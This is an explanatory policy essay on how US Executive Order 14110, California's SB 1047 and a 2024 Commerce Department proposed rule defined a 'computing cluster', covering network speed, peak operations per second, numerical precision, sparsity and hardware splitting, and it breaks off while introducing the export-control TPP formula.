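# Defining a "Computing Cluster" for Regulation: The Executive Order 14110 Threshold and Its Alternatives

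## What a computing cluster is and why a law needs to define one

A computing cluster is a group of computers joined by a fast network to work on one task. Companies train large AI models on clusters of tens of thousands of specialized chips. Some enacted and proposed AI rules apply only to clusters above a certain size, so they have to define what counts as one cluster and how to measure its size. The best-known attempt is US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. Under it, companies had to report a cluster if its machines were in a single data center, were connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second (a one followed by twenty zeros).

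### From the chip to the campus

The basic part of a computing cluster is the accelerator, or AI chip, a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia's H100, a common accelerator, draws up to 700 watts and has 80 gigabytes of memory. A large model needs many of them. Storing 405 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training) at two bytes each would fill more than ten H100s before any training began.

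Manufacturers therefore put several accelerators in one enclosed computer, called a server or, in the order's language, a machine. NVIDIA's DGX H100, for example, holds eight H100s and two conventional processors. It is 14 inches high, weighs about 130 kilograms and draws at most 10.2 kilowatts. Very fast internal links connect the eight H100s, and one network card per H100 connects the server to others.

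Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how servers of this size form a cluster.

| Unit | H100s | What joins them |
|---|---|---|
| Server | 8 | Links inside the enclosure |
| Rack (a cabinet of two servers) | 16 | One switch at the top of the rack |
| Pod (192 racks) | 3,072 | A second layer of switches, at full speed between all racks |
| Cluster (eight pods) | about 24,000 | A third layer, with one seventh of the capacity needed for full speed |

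All eight pods stood in one data center building. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023), a survey of the industry, uses "data center" to include both the computers and the infrastructure that supports them, such as power supply, cooling and security. Several such buildings on adjoining land form a campus.

Clusters have since outgrown the single building. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, write from experience at Meta that a cluster of more than 100,000 accelerators "inevitably spans multiple" buildings. Their system connects nearby buildings in a single network, but messages take longer to travel between them. Compared with a message between two chips in the same rack, a message takes 7 times as long to reach another rack in the same zone of the building, 15 times as long to reach another zone and 30 times as long to reach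 another building.

It has also become less clear where a single machine ends and a cluster begins. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 is a rack of 72 accelerators in 18 trays, with a single internal network connecting every chip to every other. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) treats it as a rack-scale system. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), calls its predecessor, the GB200 NVL72, a "server". The meaning of a law that refers to machines and the network between them will depend on whether that rack counts as one machine or eighteen.

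### Why training gathers chips in one place

Most large training runs use data parallelism, in which many copies of the model each process a different share of the data. Each copy works out how its parameters should change. The copies then pool these changes, known as gradients, and start the next step from the same updated model. In the usual synchronous form, no copy can continue until all have finished, so the slowest copy limits the speed of the run, as *When Scaling Fails* (2026) explains.

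A slow network can therefore make training take much longer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that the chips training Llama 3 had to pool gradients about every 6 seconds. If sending the gradients took 60 seconds, and the chips sat idle meanwhile, training would take roughly ten times as long. Meta's engineers also split individual layers of the model across chips. This traffic tolerates less delay, so they usually kept it inside a server. They let the exchange between copies of the model cross the wider network because it tolerates delay best.

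Synchronous training needs every chip to work at once, so failures become a bigger problem as clusters grow. Salpekar and colleagues report that with 100,000 accelerators, something fails about every 18 minutes. Restarting took up to 10 of those minutes, which left 44% of the time for training. They raised that share to 80% by organizing the chips into semi-independent groups of several thousand, each inside one building, so that the others could continue when one group failed. These groups also create natural places to divide the cluster, which matters for any rule that an owner might avoid by splitting up hardware.

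Electricity demand also gives developers a reason to spread training across sites. The largest training runs in 2025 needed well over 100 megawatts, and *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) lists GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as models already trained across more than one data center. Developers thus have a strong engineering preference for training at one site, but they can relax it when they have a reason to.

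### Operations per second and total operations

The law on this subject uses two quantities with similar names. Operations per second measure how fast hardware can do arithmetic, while total operations measure how much arithmetic a training run used from start to finish. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one Nvidia A100, an older accelerator that can perform 312 trillion operations per second. Running at that rate for a week, it completes 1.9 × 10^20 operations.

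The largest Llama 3 model shows the same relation at scale. Meta trained it on up to 16,384 H100s, each sustaining about 400 trillion operations per second, or about 41% of its theoretical peak. Together they performed about 6.6 × 10^18 operations per second. At that rate, the 3.8 × 10^25 operations in the training run would take about 67 days without interruption. A tenth of the chips, at the same efficiency, would need nearly two years. The size of a cluster therefore determines how long it takes to train a large model, and only in that way affects whether the attempt is worth making.

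Executive Order 14110 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations in total, while its threshold for clusters was a rate, measured in operations per second. Heim and Koessler observe that a threshold of the second kind applies to anyone who possesses enough hardware, whether they use it to train models or to run finished ones for customers.

### An engineering word without a fixed boundary

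Engineers had used the word "cluster" for decades before it entered AI regulation, but they never agreed on exactly what it covered. *Cluster Computing White Paper* (Baker, Sterling and colleagues, 2000) defined a "commodity cluster" as a local system of independent computers and a network dedicated to connecting them. "Local" meant that a single administration supervised all the parts, which were usually in one room. Each computer had to be an ordinary commercial product that could work alone. Under this definition, where one cluster ends and another begins depends on who manages the equipment. Two companies with equipment side by side in one hall have two clusters, and a company that moved half its servers to a separately managed subsidiary might also have two.

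The TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest computers, counted a parallel computer as a cluster if it had more nodes (separate computers) than processors per node, and as a "constellation" if it had fewer (Lippert, *Recent development and perspectives of machines for lattice QCD*, 2003). If accelerators count as processors, two eight-chip H100 servers make a constellation, eight fall into neither class, and nine make a cluster. The result also depends on what counts as a node. A single 72-chip rack is a cluster if it is counted as 18 nodes of four chips, but if each rack is counted as one node, it takes 73 racks and 5,256 chips to make a cluster. The rule was serviceable for sorting designs, which was its purpose, but it puts nine servers in the same class as Meta's 24,000 chips.

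Even specialists have disagreed about how broadly to use the word "cluster." *High performance computing*, a reply to an earlier survey of the field, objected that the survey applied the term to "essentially all parallel computers" assembled from replicated components.

Pilz and Heim, writing with AI governance in mind, use "compute cluster" for an aggregation of hardware in a data center with high-bandwidth connections between its parts. One data center may host several. They acknowledge that no standardized definition exists and that the boundaries between types of cluster are continuous. Their definition comes closest to what matters for training because it depends on whether the chips can exchange data quickly, but it doesn't specify how quickly. Meta's eight pods could therefore be one cluster or eight, depending on whether the thinner third layer of switches counts as a high-bandwidth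 connection.

Baker and Sterling's white paper warns that definitions can be "overly constraining" and may exclude a system that intuition would include, so that in the end "common sense must prevail". Engineers can work with that standard, but a company that faces a penalty for failing to report a cluster, or the loss of the cluster itself, needs to know in advance whether the legal definition covers its system.

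### What the definition is for

How precise a definition needs to be depends on the legal consequences of meeting it. The lightest is a duty to report, under which the owner files some paperwork and the government learns where large clusters are. Licensing is stricter, since the owner needs permission to build or run the cluster. The most severe is for the state to own the cluster itself. A careless definition does little harm if it only triggers reporting, but a great deal if it triggers state ownership.

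For thresholds on total training operations, Heim and Koessler argue that cruder measures of risk should trigger cheaper and less final requirements, and that stricter requirements call for a higher threshold. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) goes further, arguing that such thresholds are too imperfect a proxy for risk to determine whether a dangerous activity may go ahead. Both works concern the computation used to train a particular model. A cluster's capacity is a less direct measure of risk, because the owner may never train a dangerous model on it. This objection is weaker where a government wants to control the hardware itself, for instance because a very large cluster is a strategic asset whatever it currently runs. Even then, the government needs a reason for the size it chooses as the threshold.

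Proposed thresholds vary widely with their purpose. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which set thresholds. The one it lists under Aguirre would regulate hardware from 10^18 operations per second and prohibit it above 10^20, the figure that triggered a report under the American order. The one under Miotti sets both thresholds ten times lower. The draft treaty on superintelligence sets a much lower threshold, covering any set of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s. One of Meta's racks has exactly that capacity, so adding a third server would bring it under the treaty.

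### Five tests of a good definition

Heim and Koessler list six features that make total training operations useful to a regulator, including that they track risk, developers can estimate them in advance, and outsiders can verify them. A cluster definition covers a piece of infrastructure with an owner and an address rather than a training run, so the list needs some adjustment. Five questions apply to every definition compared here.

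1. *Does it track the ability to train large models?* A good definition catches hardware that could finish a large training run in a useful time and leaves out hardware that could not. The number of chips matters for this, and so do their speed and the network between them. Twenty thousand accelerators rented out in small, unconnected lots are a poor tool for training one model.

2. *Can a regulator apply it before construction?* A licensing authority wants to decide while the site is still a plan, and an investor wants to know what rules will govern the building. At that stage the owner may not have chosen the chips or laid out the network.

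3. *Can an outsider check it?* Pilz and Heim found that operators hardly ever publish the computing performance of their hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that no existing regime has an independent technical means of verifying the training operations that developers report. A definition that depends on facts only the owner knows is as reliable as the owner's declaration.

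4. *Does it resist splitting?* Splitting means dividing hardware into units that each fall below the threshold. Heim and Koessler consider total training operations hard to evade, because a developer who uses fewer of them generally gets a weaker model. Clusters lack this protection. An owner can divide one on paper, or across two buildings, and lose little if the parts can still train together. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, accordingly want inspectors to rule out large decentralized collections of chips as well as hidden data centers.

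5. *Does it keep its meaning as hardware improves?* The National Research Council's *Getting Up to Speed* (2005) notes that "supercomputer" has only ever meant something relative to the computers of its day. Until 1994, US export controls applied the term from 195 million theoretical operations per second. A single H100 in Meta's training run sustained about two million times that figure, although the two measures do not count operations in quite the same way.

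Some of these demands conflict. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of how such systems have grown, addresses the fifth by including a system only if it has at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time. This moving threshold suits a dataset and keeps the category from filling up with obsolete equipment. But an owner planning a site that will open in three years cannot know what the threshold will be by then, which makes the second demand harder to meet.

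## The 2023 order's definition and the 2024 redraft

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start collecting reports on very capable AI models and "large-scale" computing clusters. The Secretary was to decide which models and clusters were big enough to report, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and to update the conditions regularly. Default conditions applied until the Secretary set others. The default for clusters, in section 4.2(b)(ii), contains several ambiguous words.

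### The clause, phrase by phrase

The clause covers any computing cluster that "has a set of machines" meeting three tests. The order defines 33 terms, but not "machine", "computing cluster" or "datacenter". Counting a 72-chip rack as one machine or eighteen makes no difference to the capacity test, but it can affect the network test, which ignores links inside a machine. On the plain meaning of "has", a cluster qualifies if some part of it passes all three tests.

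The machines in the set had to be "physically co-located in a single datacenter". An owner with 60% of the required capacity in each of two data centers therefore had no cluster to report, however fast the link between them. The order did not specify whether neighboring buildings on one campus counted as a single data center.

The machines must also be "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s". Two machines are transitively connected if a chain of sufficiently fast links joins them, directly or through other devices. Servers in a real cluster reach each other through switches, so almost no machines would count as connected if the definition required direct links. The clause does not specify where to measure the speed, for example per chip or per server.

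The last criterion is a "theoretical maximum computing capacity" of 10^20 operations per second, the combined peak of about 100,000 H100s at the precision Meta used for Llama 3. Read literally, this covers only clusters with exactly that capacity. The figure is presumably meant as a minimum, although the order uses "over" for the network speed and "greater than" for the number of operations used to train a model.

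The order counts "integer or floating-point operations", meaning arithmetic on whole numbers or on numbers stored in the computer's version of scientific notation. It defines these as any "mathematical operation or assignment" involving such numbers. An assignment stores a value, a step engineers don't normally count when they rate a chip. The basic step in AI training is a multiply-accumulate, which multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Engineers usually count it as two operations. It could also count as one, because a chip can do it in a single instruction, or as three if storing the result is included, as the order's definition seems to allow. The choice changes the size of the smallest reportable cluster by up to a factor of three.

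The clause ends with the words "for training AI", which could describe the kind of arithmetic to be measured or limit the definition to clusters the owner intends for training. On the second reading, a company that used 100,000 chips only to run finished models for customers would have nothing to report, although it could later switch the same chips to training.

### Two uses of the same test

The definition mainly determined which clusters had to be reported under section 4.2(a)(ii). Any individual or organization that acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" had to report its existence, location and total computing power, but did not need permission to build or run it. Because the duty covered possession as well as acquisition, a cloud company and a tenant that leased a whole cluster might both have had to report the same machines. The order based this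 duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president collect information about the industries that national defense depends on.

Section 4.2(c) used the same three tests for a different purpose. It directed the Secretary to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained models that could be useful for malicious hacking. Until the Secretary decided which models those were, a model counted if it required more than 10^26 operations and its developer trained it on a cluster that met all three tests.

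The word "and" made this provision much narrower than the domestic one. A US company had to report if it crossed either the model threshold or the cluster threshold, while a foreign customer's training run had to meet both to be reportable. A cluster of 10^19 operations per second, a tenth of the threshold, would complete 10^26 operations in about 116 days at full theoretical speed, or in a little over nine months at the 41% of peak that Meta achieved with Llama 3. Under the default, the cloud company would not have had to report this slow but feasible run, or one divided between two data centers that were each below 10^20 operations per second.

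### California's version

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), an AI safety bill passed that August, adapted the federal definition. It defined a computing cluster as a set of machines transitively connected at over 100 gigabits per second, with a peak capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, that "can be used for training artificial intelligence". The words "at least" turn the figure into a minimum. Because the bill says "can be used", a cluster that currently only runs finished models would still count if its hardware could train them.

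The single-data-center test is missing. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* quotes an earlier version that also lacked the test, so the final amendments did not remove it.

California also attached different duties to the definition. An operator's duties began only when a customer used enough computing power to train a "covered model", which until 2027 generally meant one that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. The operator then had to identify the customer, record the source of payment, assess whether the customer planned to train such a model, and keep records for seven years. It also had to be able to promptly shut down whatever the customer was running. Operators faced penalties of up to $50,000 for a first violation and up to $10 million for a related series of violations.

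The California Legislature also anticipated companies that might divide themselves up to avoid liability. Its bill required courts to disregard corporate formalities where affiliated companies had structured themselves unreasonably to limit liability and the structure would frustrate the recovery of penalties. The bill also required a state agency to update the operation thresholds for covered models every year, but it had no such mechanism for the cluster figures, so changing them would have taken a new statute.

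Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. By then the federal government had published its own revision.

### The September 2024 redraft

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, published a proposed rule in the Federal Register on September 11, 2024. The rule would have made reporting a permanent duty and replaced the order's cluster definition.

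| | Executive order, October 2023 | SB 1047, August 2024 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | A single data center | No test | No test |
| Network between machines | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
| Peak operations per second | "of" 10^20 | At least 10^20 | Greater than 10^20 |
| Sparsity | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Multiply-accumulate | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Two operations |
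| Connection with AI | "for training AI" | Usable for training AI | "for AI training" |

Dropping the single-data-center requirement widened the definition to include machines in several buildings if a fast enough network joined them. An owner could no longer avoid the definition just by putting half the hardware next door. However, the text of the regulation still required "data center networking", while the agency's introduction referred only to "networking". An owner might have argued that a long-distance cable between two sites is not data center networking.

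Raising the minimum network speed narrowed the definition. Machines joined at 200 Gbit/s would have met the order's speed requirement but not the rule's. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024) described the rule as adopting a higher threshold than the order's. That is correct for network speed, but removing the location test broadened the definition. Whether the rule would have covered more clusters or fewer depends on how owners had built them.

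The other edits made the count more definite. BIS corrected the order's "of" to "greater than". It added "without sparsity" to exclude a hardware shortcut for skipping zeros, which manufacturers often use to advertise twice the ordinary speed. Without those words, an owner who used the advertised figure would have reached the threshold with half as many chips. BIS also counted a multiply-accumulate as two operations, where the order had left unclear whether it was one, two or three. It dropped the order's definitions of integer and floating-point operations, including their odd reference to assignments. It wrote "computational operations" instead and gave integer and floating-point operations as examples, which would let the rule cover other kinds of arithmetic.

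BIS gave a reason for only one of these changes, describing the multiply-accumulate rule as "consistent with industry conventions". The Federal Register notice does not explain the new network speed or the missing location test, the two changes most likely to decide whether a given site was covered. BIS invited comments on them only as "proposed updated collection parameters". The notice was also inconsistent about which test applied. In the introduction, BIS wrote that it had included the order's technical conditions and was also seeking comments on the updated ones, but the regulation itself contained only the updated version.

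### Who would have reported, and what

BIS had already collected information once, through a mandatory survey issued on January 26, 2024, two days before the order's deadline. BIS sent it to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, the most capable models. This was a natural way to reach AI developers, but it may have missed companies that owned very large clusters and only rented them out.

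Under the proposed rule, companies would have notified BIS every quarter of any qualifying cluster that they were acquiring or developing, or planned to acquire or develop within six months. They would therefore have had to apply the definition to clusters that they had not finished building. After a notification, BIS would have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. The duty would have covered US companies, including their foreign branches, so a cluster outside the country could have counted. Failure to comply could have brought a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison, according to Mayer Brown.

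BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models or clusters, all of them well-resourced technology companies. The lower limit of zero is strange because BIS had surveyed the industry eight months earlier. The survey answers were confidential by law, which may explain the wide range. The estimate also combined models and clusters, so we can't tell from it how many companies had a qualifying cluster.

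BIS estimated the total paperwork at 5,000 hours a year. Divided among 15 companies, this comes to about 333 hours each, or 83 hours per quarterly report. *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association*, from a technology trade group, called this a vast underestimate. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) surveyed its members and reached a similar conclusion, because a report would involve engineers, model testers, lawyers and the staff who forecast customer demand. Both groups wanted less frequent reports. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) called the cost of reporting minimal compared with that of developing large models or running the clusters.

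Neither trade group offered its own estimate. Even if BIS's figure was ten times too low, each company would need fewer than two full-time employees for the work, a small expense for the owner of 100,000 accelerators. Much of the effort would also have gone into questions about models. None of the four topics BIS had to ask about dealt with clusters, although the executive order required owners to report each cluster's location and computing power. The list was not exhaustive, so BIS could have added its own questions.

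The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, noticed the gap and proposed a fifth topic for clusters. The topic included the type and number of chips, the connections between them, total power use, planned expansions and agreements with electricity suppliers. It also covered how much of each cluster's capacity went to training and how much to running finished models. With these answers, the government could have compared a definition based on operations per second with others based on power or chip count at the same sites.

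MIRI also wanted information on cloud customers who stayed below the reporting threshold, because their purchases might be attempts to avoid it. This would help identify developers who rent moderate amounts of capacity from several providers, a kind of splitting that no definition of a physical cluster can capture.

### The dispute over counting and repeat reports

The trade groups focused on whether companies could apply the rule consistently. CCIA noted that computing power can be calculated in several ways and asked BIS for consistent guidance that draws on principles from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) made the same request. But those principles concern the total operations used to train a model, so they would not settle how to add up the peak capacity of a cluster with several kinds of chip.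 The instructions on sparsity and multiply-accumulates addressed part of that problem but did not specify which numerical precision to use.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked whether a company that has reported a cluster once must report it again every quarter. CCIA also found the rule unclear on this point and proposed that a company should only have to confirm that the cluster was still operating.

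The confusion came partly from a change of verb. The order applied to anyone who "possesses" a cluster, which is a continuing state, while the rule applied to "coming into possession" of one, which happens once. Under the rule's wording, a company that bought a cluster in March and left it unchanged would seem to have nothing new to report in July. But according to the introduction in the Federal Register, companies had to keep filing for as long as they met the reporting requirements, with a simple notification when nothing had changed. This is close to what CCIA wanted, and a sentence in the regulation itself would have resolved the matter. The distinction would be more serious in a licensing law, where it would determine whether an existing cluster needs a license.

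### Computing power or performance

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally favors light regulation of technology, opposed any trigger based on computing power in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule*. It argued that some models that take enormous amounts of computation are harmless, while a more efficient model could be dangerous and escape notice. It recommended that the government set thresholds based on what a model can do and revise them as AI improved. The AI Safety Institute, also part of the Commerce Department, had already proposed assessing risk by capability in its draft guidelines of July 2024.

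MIRI accepted much of this criticism. It noted that developers can improve a finished model by training it a little more or letting it compute longer before it answers. It also cited an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. But it still considered training computation the best measure available and wanted BIS to keep it until a better one appeared. The Center for AI Policy also supported using computing power as an interim threshold that would change over time.

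This dispute was mainly about models, and the objection is much weaker for clusters. A regulator can test a finished model for dangerous abilities, but what a cluster can do depends on the software someone later runs on it. A performance threshold also cannot apply until a model exists, whereas BIS wanted to know which companies had the hardware to build one. That requires a physical measure, such as operations per second, number of chips or electric power.

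If the eight-month halving held, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in October 2023 would take about an eighth as many two years later, and a cluster an eighth of the size could train it in the same time. MIRI therefore expected that BIS might have to lower its thresholds. BIS seemed to expect to raise them, noting that updates might limit how many additional companies the rule affected as the industry grew. The two positions follow from different aims. A threshold has to fall as training becomes more efficient if it is meant to capture a fixed level of danger, but it has to rise as clusters grow if it is meant to capture only the largest owners.

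### Whether 10^20 was the right number

The most direct comment on the cluster clause comes from Chaudhry (2024), who wrote *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. He recommended a national registry of large collections of AI chips, which he defined in the order's words, including the single data center and the 100 Gbit/s network. In a footnote, he suggested that 10^19 operations per second might be a better threshold than 10^20.

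Chaudhry arrived at 10^19 by comparing the order's thresholds for clusters and models. A cluster with a capacity of 10^20 operations per second can in theory complete 10^26 operations, enough to make a model reportable, in 11 days. He thought it more sensible to ask which clusters could do this within one quarter, which gives 10^19 to the nearest power of ten. For models trained mainly on biological data, the order set a lower limit of 10^23 operations, which a 10^20 cluster could in theory reach in about 17 minutes.

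These times assume the hardware runs at its theoretical peak. At Meta's 41% utilization, the 11 days become about four weeks, and finishing in 90 days would take a capacity of roughly 3 × 10^19 operations per second. Chaudhry's argument therefore supports a threshold about a third as high as the order's, and his rounder figure would also cover slower clusters. He was right about the underlying problem. BIS wanted to identify companies with the hardware to develop highly capable models, but a company could have had enough to train one in a few months without having a reportable cluster. The government would still have learned of the training run through the separate model threshold, but without the earlier warning that a hardware report could provide.

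Chaudhry also wanted a way to check what owners reported. Chip makers would report large sales, data centers would report the type and number of their chips, and developers would report the hardware they used, so that the government could compare the three sets of reports. Later, chips' responses to timed signals would help prove their location.

The two changes that BIS had left unexplained, the new network speed and the removal of the single-data-center test, attracted little attention. MIRI, SIIA, CCIA and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce all commented without discussing either. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, focused on giving outside evaluators and other third parties a role in reporting.

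### Revocation

President Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025, just under 15 months after President Biden signed it. *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025) lists it among 78 revoked items. The general reasons it gives concern diversity programs, immigration and climate policy, not computing clusters. It also directed two presidential advisers to review everything agencies had done under the listed orders and to rescind, replace or amend those actions as appropriate.

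BIS does not appear to have completed or formally withdrawn the proposed rule. FR Tracker's *Docket No. 240905-0231* lists only the September 2024 proposal. If BIS set no other conditions before the order was revoked, the default definition applied the whole time the order was in force.

In the Federal Register notice, BIS cited as its legal authority the Defense Production Act and Executive Order 13603, a 2012 order that delegated the president's powers under the act to the Commerce Department. Trump's list of rescinded orders did not include the 2012 order. A later administration could therefore probably ask companies about their clusters again without a new statute, though it would have to write a new definition or revive one of these. The Center for AI Policy had urged Congress to authorize the reports explicitly, which would have prevented a president from ending them by executive order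 alone.

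## Peak operations per second as the measure of size

To find a cluster's peak capacity, the owner multiplies the number of accelerators by the rated speed of each. If the cluster has several types of chip, the owner does this for each type and adds the results. The calculation requires only a purchase list and the manufacturers' data sheets.

A chip's rated speed is the number of its arithmetic units multiplied by the cycles they run per second and the operations each unit does per cycle. The MI300A, an accelerator that the chip maker AMD launched in December 2023, has 912 units for matrix arithmetic, which run at up to 2.1 billion cycles per second. AMD gives the chip's 16-bit speed as 980.6 trillion operations per second, so each unit must do 512 operations per cycle. The chip would sustain that speed only if every unit had new numbers to work on in every cycle, but in real programs some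 units have to wait for data.

AMD also lists a speed of 1,960 trillion operations per second for 8-bit numbers, or 3,920 trillion with sparsity. These are all peak speeds of one chip, and the order did not specify which to use. Its text, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), describes floating-point numbers as typically built from "an integer of fixed precision" but does not specify the precision, either there or in its definition of an integer operation.

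### How precision and sparsity change the count

Precision is the number of bits a computer uses to store each number. Shorter numbers are less exact, but they take up less memory and a chip can process more of them at once. According to NVIDIA (2022), 8-bit numbers need half the storage of 16-bit numbers, and the H100 processes them twice as fast. Precision therefore makes a large difference to how the order's threshold applies. The speeds below come from NVIDIA's current specifications for the SXM version of the H100, the one used in large training clusters.

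| Type of operation | Peak speed of one H100 (trillion per second) | H100s needed to reach 10^20 |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit, ordinary units | 34 | about 2.9 million |
| 32-bit, ordinary units | 67 | about 1.5 million |
| 16-bit, matrix units | 989 | about 101,000 |
| 8-bit, matrix units | 1,979 | about 50,500 |
| 8-bit, matrix units, with sparsity | 3,958 | about 25,300 |

The words "for training AI" help to rule out the first two rows, because developers do most of the arithmetic for large models with shorter numbers, but the wording doesn't settle the choice between 16 and 8 bits. Meta trained Llama 3 at 16 bits, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, notes in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* that several leading developers have trained at 8. A single training run can also use both, since the H100 comes with software that switches between them from one layer of a model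 to the next.

Sparsity, the shortcut for skipping zeros, works because some numbers in a trained model contribute little, so engineers can set them to zero without much loss of quality. If two of every four neighboring numbers are zero, Nvidia's chips skip them and finish in half the time. Nvidia counts the skipped operations as if the chip had done them, which doubles the rated speed. The shortcut suits finished models because the numbers keep changing during training, and a developer can't easily fix half of them at zero. Clark writes that the doubling "generally isn't relevant for training".

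Data sheets make this easy to miss. NVIDIA (2024) lists the H100's speeds with sparsity and gives the fact that speeds without it are half as high in a footnote. Clark complained that the data sheet he used didn't contain enough information to work this out. In its 2022 announcement, Nvidia advertised a system of 256 H100s as delivering 10^18 operations per second, a figure that assumes 8-bit numbers and sparsity. A hundred such systems would reach the order's threshold by that figure, but only about a quarter of it at 16 bits without sparsity.

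The best reading of the order is probably 50,500 H100s, the fourth row of the table. "Theoretical maximum" suggests the fastest format the chip offers, while "for training AI" excludes speeds that can't be used in training. But a company with 60,000 H100s that trained only at 16 bits could have argued in good faith that it had nothing to report. The 2024 proposal excluded sparsity, which would have removed only the last row.

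Even at a fixed precision, "100,000 H100s" only approximates the legal threshold. The 2024 data sheet rounds the chip's 16-bit speed to 1,000 trillion operations per second, which puts the threshold at exactly 100,000 chips, whereas the current specifications put it at about 101,000. An owner with 100,500 chips would therefore be over the threshold according to the data sheet but under it according to the current specifications. Nvidia also sells slower versions under the same name. Reaching 10^20 at 16 bits takes about 120,000 of the H100 NVL, or 125,000 of the version that plugs into a standard expansion slot.

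The Commerce Department had written a more precise test a year earlier. Its October 2022 definition of a "supercomputer" for export controls, quoted by the accounting and consulting firm KPMG (2022), covers systems with a peak of at least 100 × 10^15 operations per second at 64 bits, or 200 × 10^15 at 32 bits. About 3,000 H100s meet the 32-bit threshold. Meeting the 64-bit threshold takes about 2,900 if the owner counts the ordinary units, or 1,500 if the owner counts the matrix units, which are twice as fast. Specifying the precision greatly narrows the range of answers, but a definition also has to specify which circuits to count.

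### Chips on sale in 2026

A cluster of newer accelerators needs far fewer chips to reach 10^20 operations per second, partly because the chips are faster and partly because they can calculate with 4-bit numbers. Nvidia rates each accelerator in its GB300 NVL72 rack at roughly 2,500 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, 5,000 trillion at 8 bits and 15,000 trillion at 4 bits, all without sparsity. At those speeds, a cluster reaches the order's threshold with about 40,000 chips at 16 bits, 20,000 at 8 bits or 6,700 (93 racks) at 4 bits. With sparsity, the 4-bit speed rises to about 20,000 trillion, and 5,000 chips are enough.

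Only part of this drop reflects better hardware. The fall from 101,000 H100s to 40,000 of the newer chips, both measured at 16 bits, reflects a real gain of about two and a half times per chip. The further drop to 6,700 comes entirely from counting operations on shorter numbers. If a threshold doesn't specify a precision, the number of chips needed to reach it therefore falls whenever manufacturers add a shorter format, even if the new chips are no faster at the older formats.

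It is also unclear when a 4-bit speed should count as capacity "for training AI". Running a finished model tolerates low precision better than training does, so a developer may use 4-bit arithmetic to serve customers and higher precision to train. If developers find ways to do most of their training at 4 bits, a site with 10,000 GB300 accelerators could cross the threshold with no change to the site or the law, and its owner would have trouble determining the date it became reportable.

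### The link to the threshold for models

A cluster with a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second, one of the order's two thresholds, would take a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, to reach the other threshold of 10^26 operations if it ran at that peak. Chaudhry's objection started from this figure. At 40% of peak, the cluster would take about 29 days.

Clark's estimate of training costs is a check on the second figure. He calculated that 10^26 operations take 34.7 million hours of H100 time at 8 bits and 40% of peak. 50,500 chips would take about 29 days to do this, as before. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $69 million. Clark then added 50% for software faults, hardware problems and mistakes, which raises the cost to $104 million and would lengthen the run to about six weeks.

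The order doesn't explain why it set the cluster threshold at 10^20. Only the provision on foreign cloud customers connects that number to the training threshold, by requiring both. BIS came closer in its 2024 Federal Register proposal, where it wrote that it was collecting information from companies that "have the computing hardware necessary to develop" powerful models. That supports the idea that the government wanted to find hardware capable of a reportable training run, but it doesn't explain why the hardware should be able to finish in one month rather than three, the period Chaudhry preferred. The drafters may have calculated a training time or just picked a round number that only a few companies could reach.

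The calculation also assumes that both thresholds count the same kind of operation. Suppose an owner reaches 10^20 operations per second with 25,300 H100s by counting 8-bit operations with sparsity, and then trains at 16 bits without it. The cluster's peak for that training is a quarter of 10^20, so 10^26 operations would take about 116 days at 40% of peak. The smallest reportable H100 cluster could therefore need one month or nearly four to train a reportable model, depending on how the owner counts operations.

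### Weighting operations by their length

BIS had already published a partial solution, five days before President Biden signed the order. For export controls on chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak number of multiply-accumulates per second, in trillions. The formula multiplies it by 2 because each multiply-accumulate counts as two operations. The bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication. An exporter must use the highest speed the manufacturer advertises, excluding any gain from sparsity. If a chip offers several bit lengths, the exporter must use the one that gives the highest TPP.

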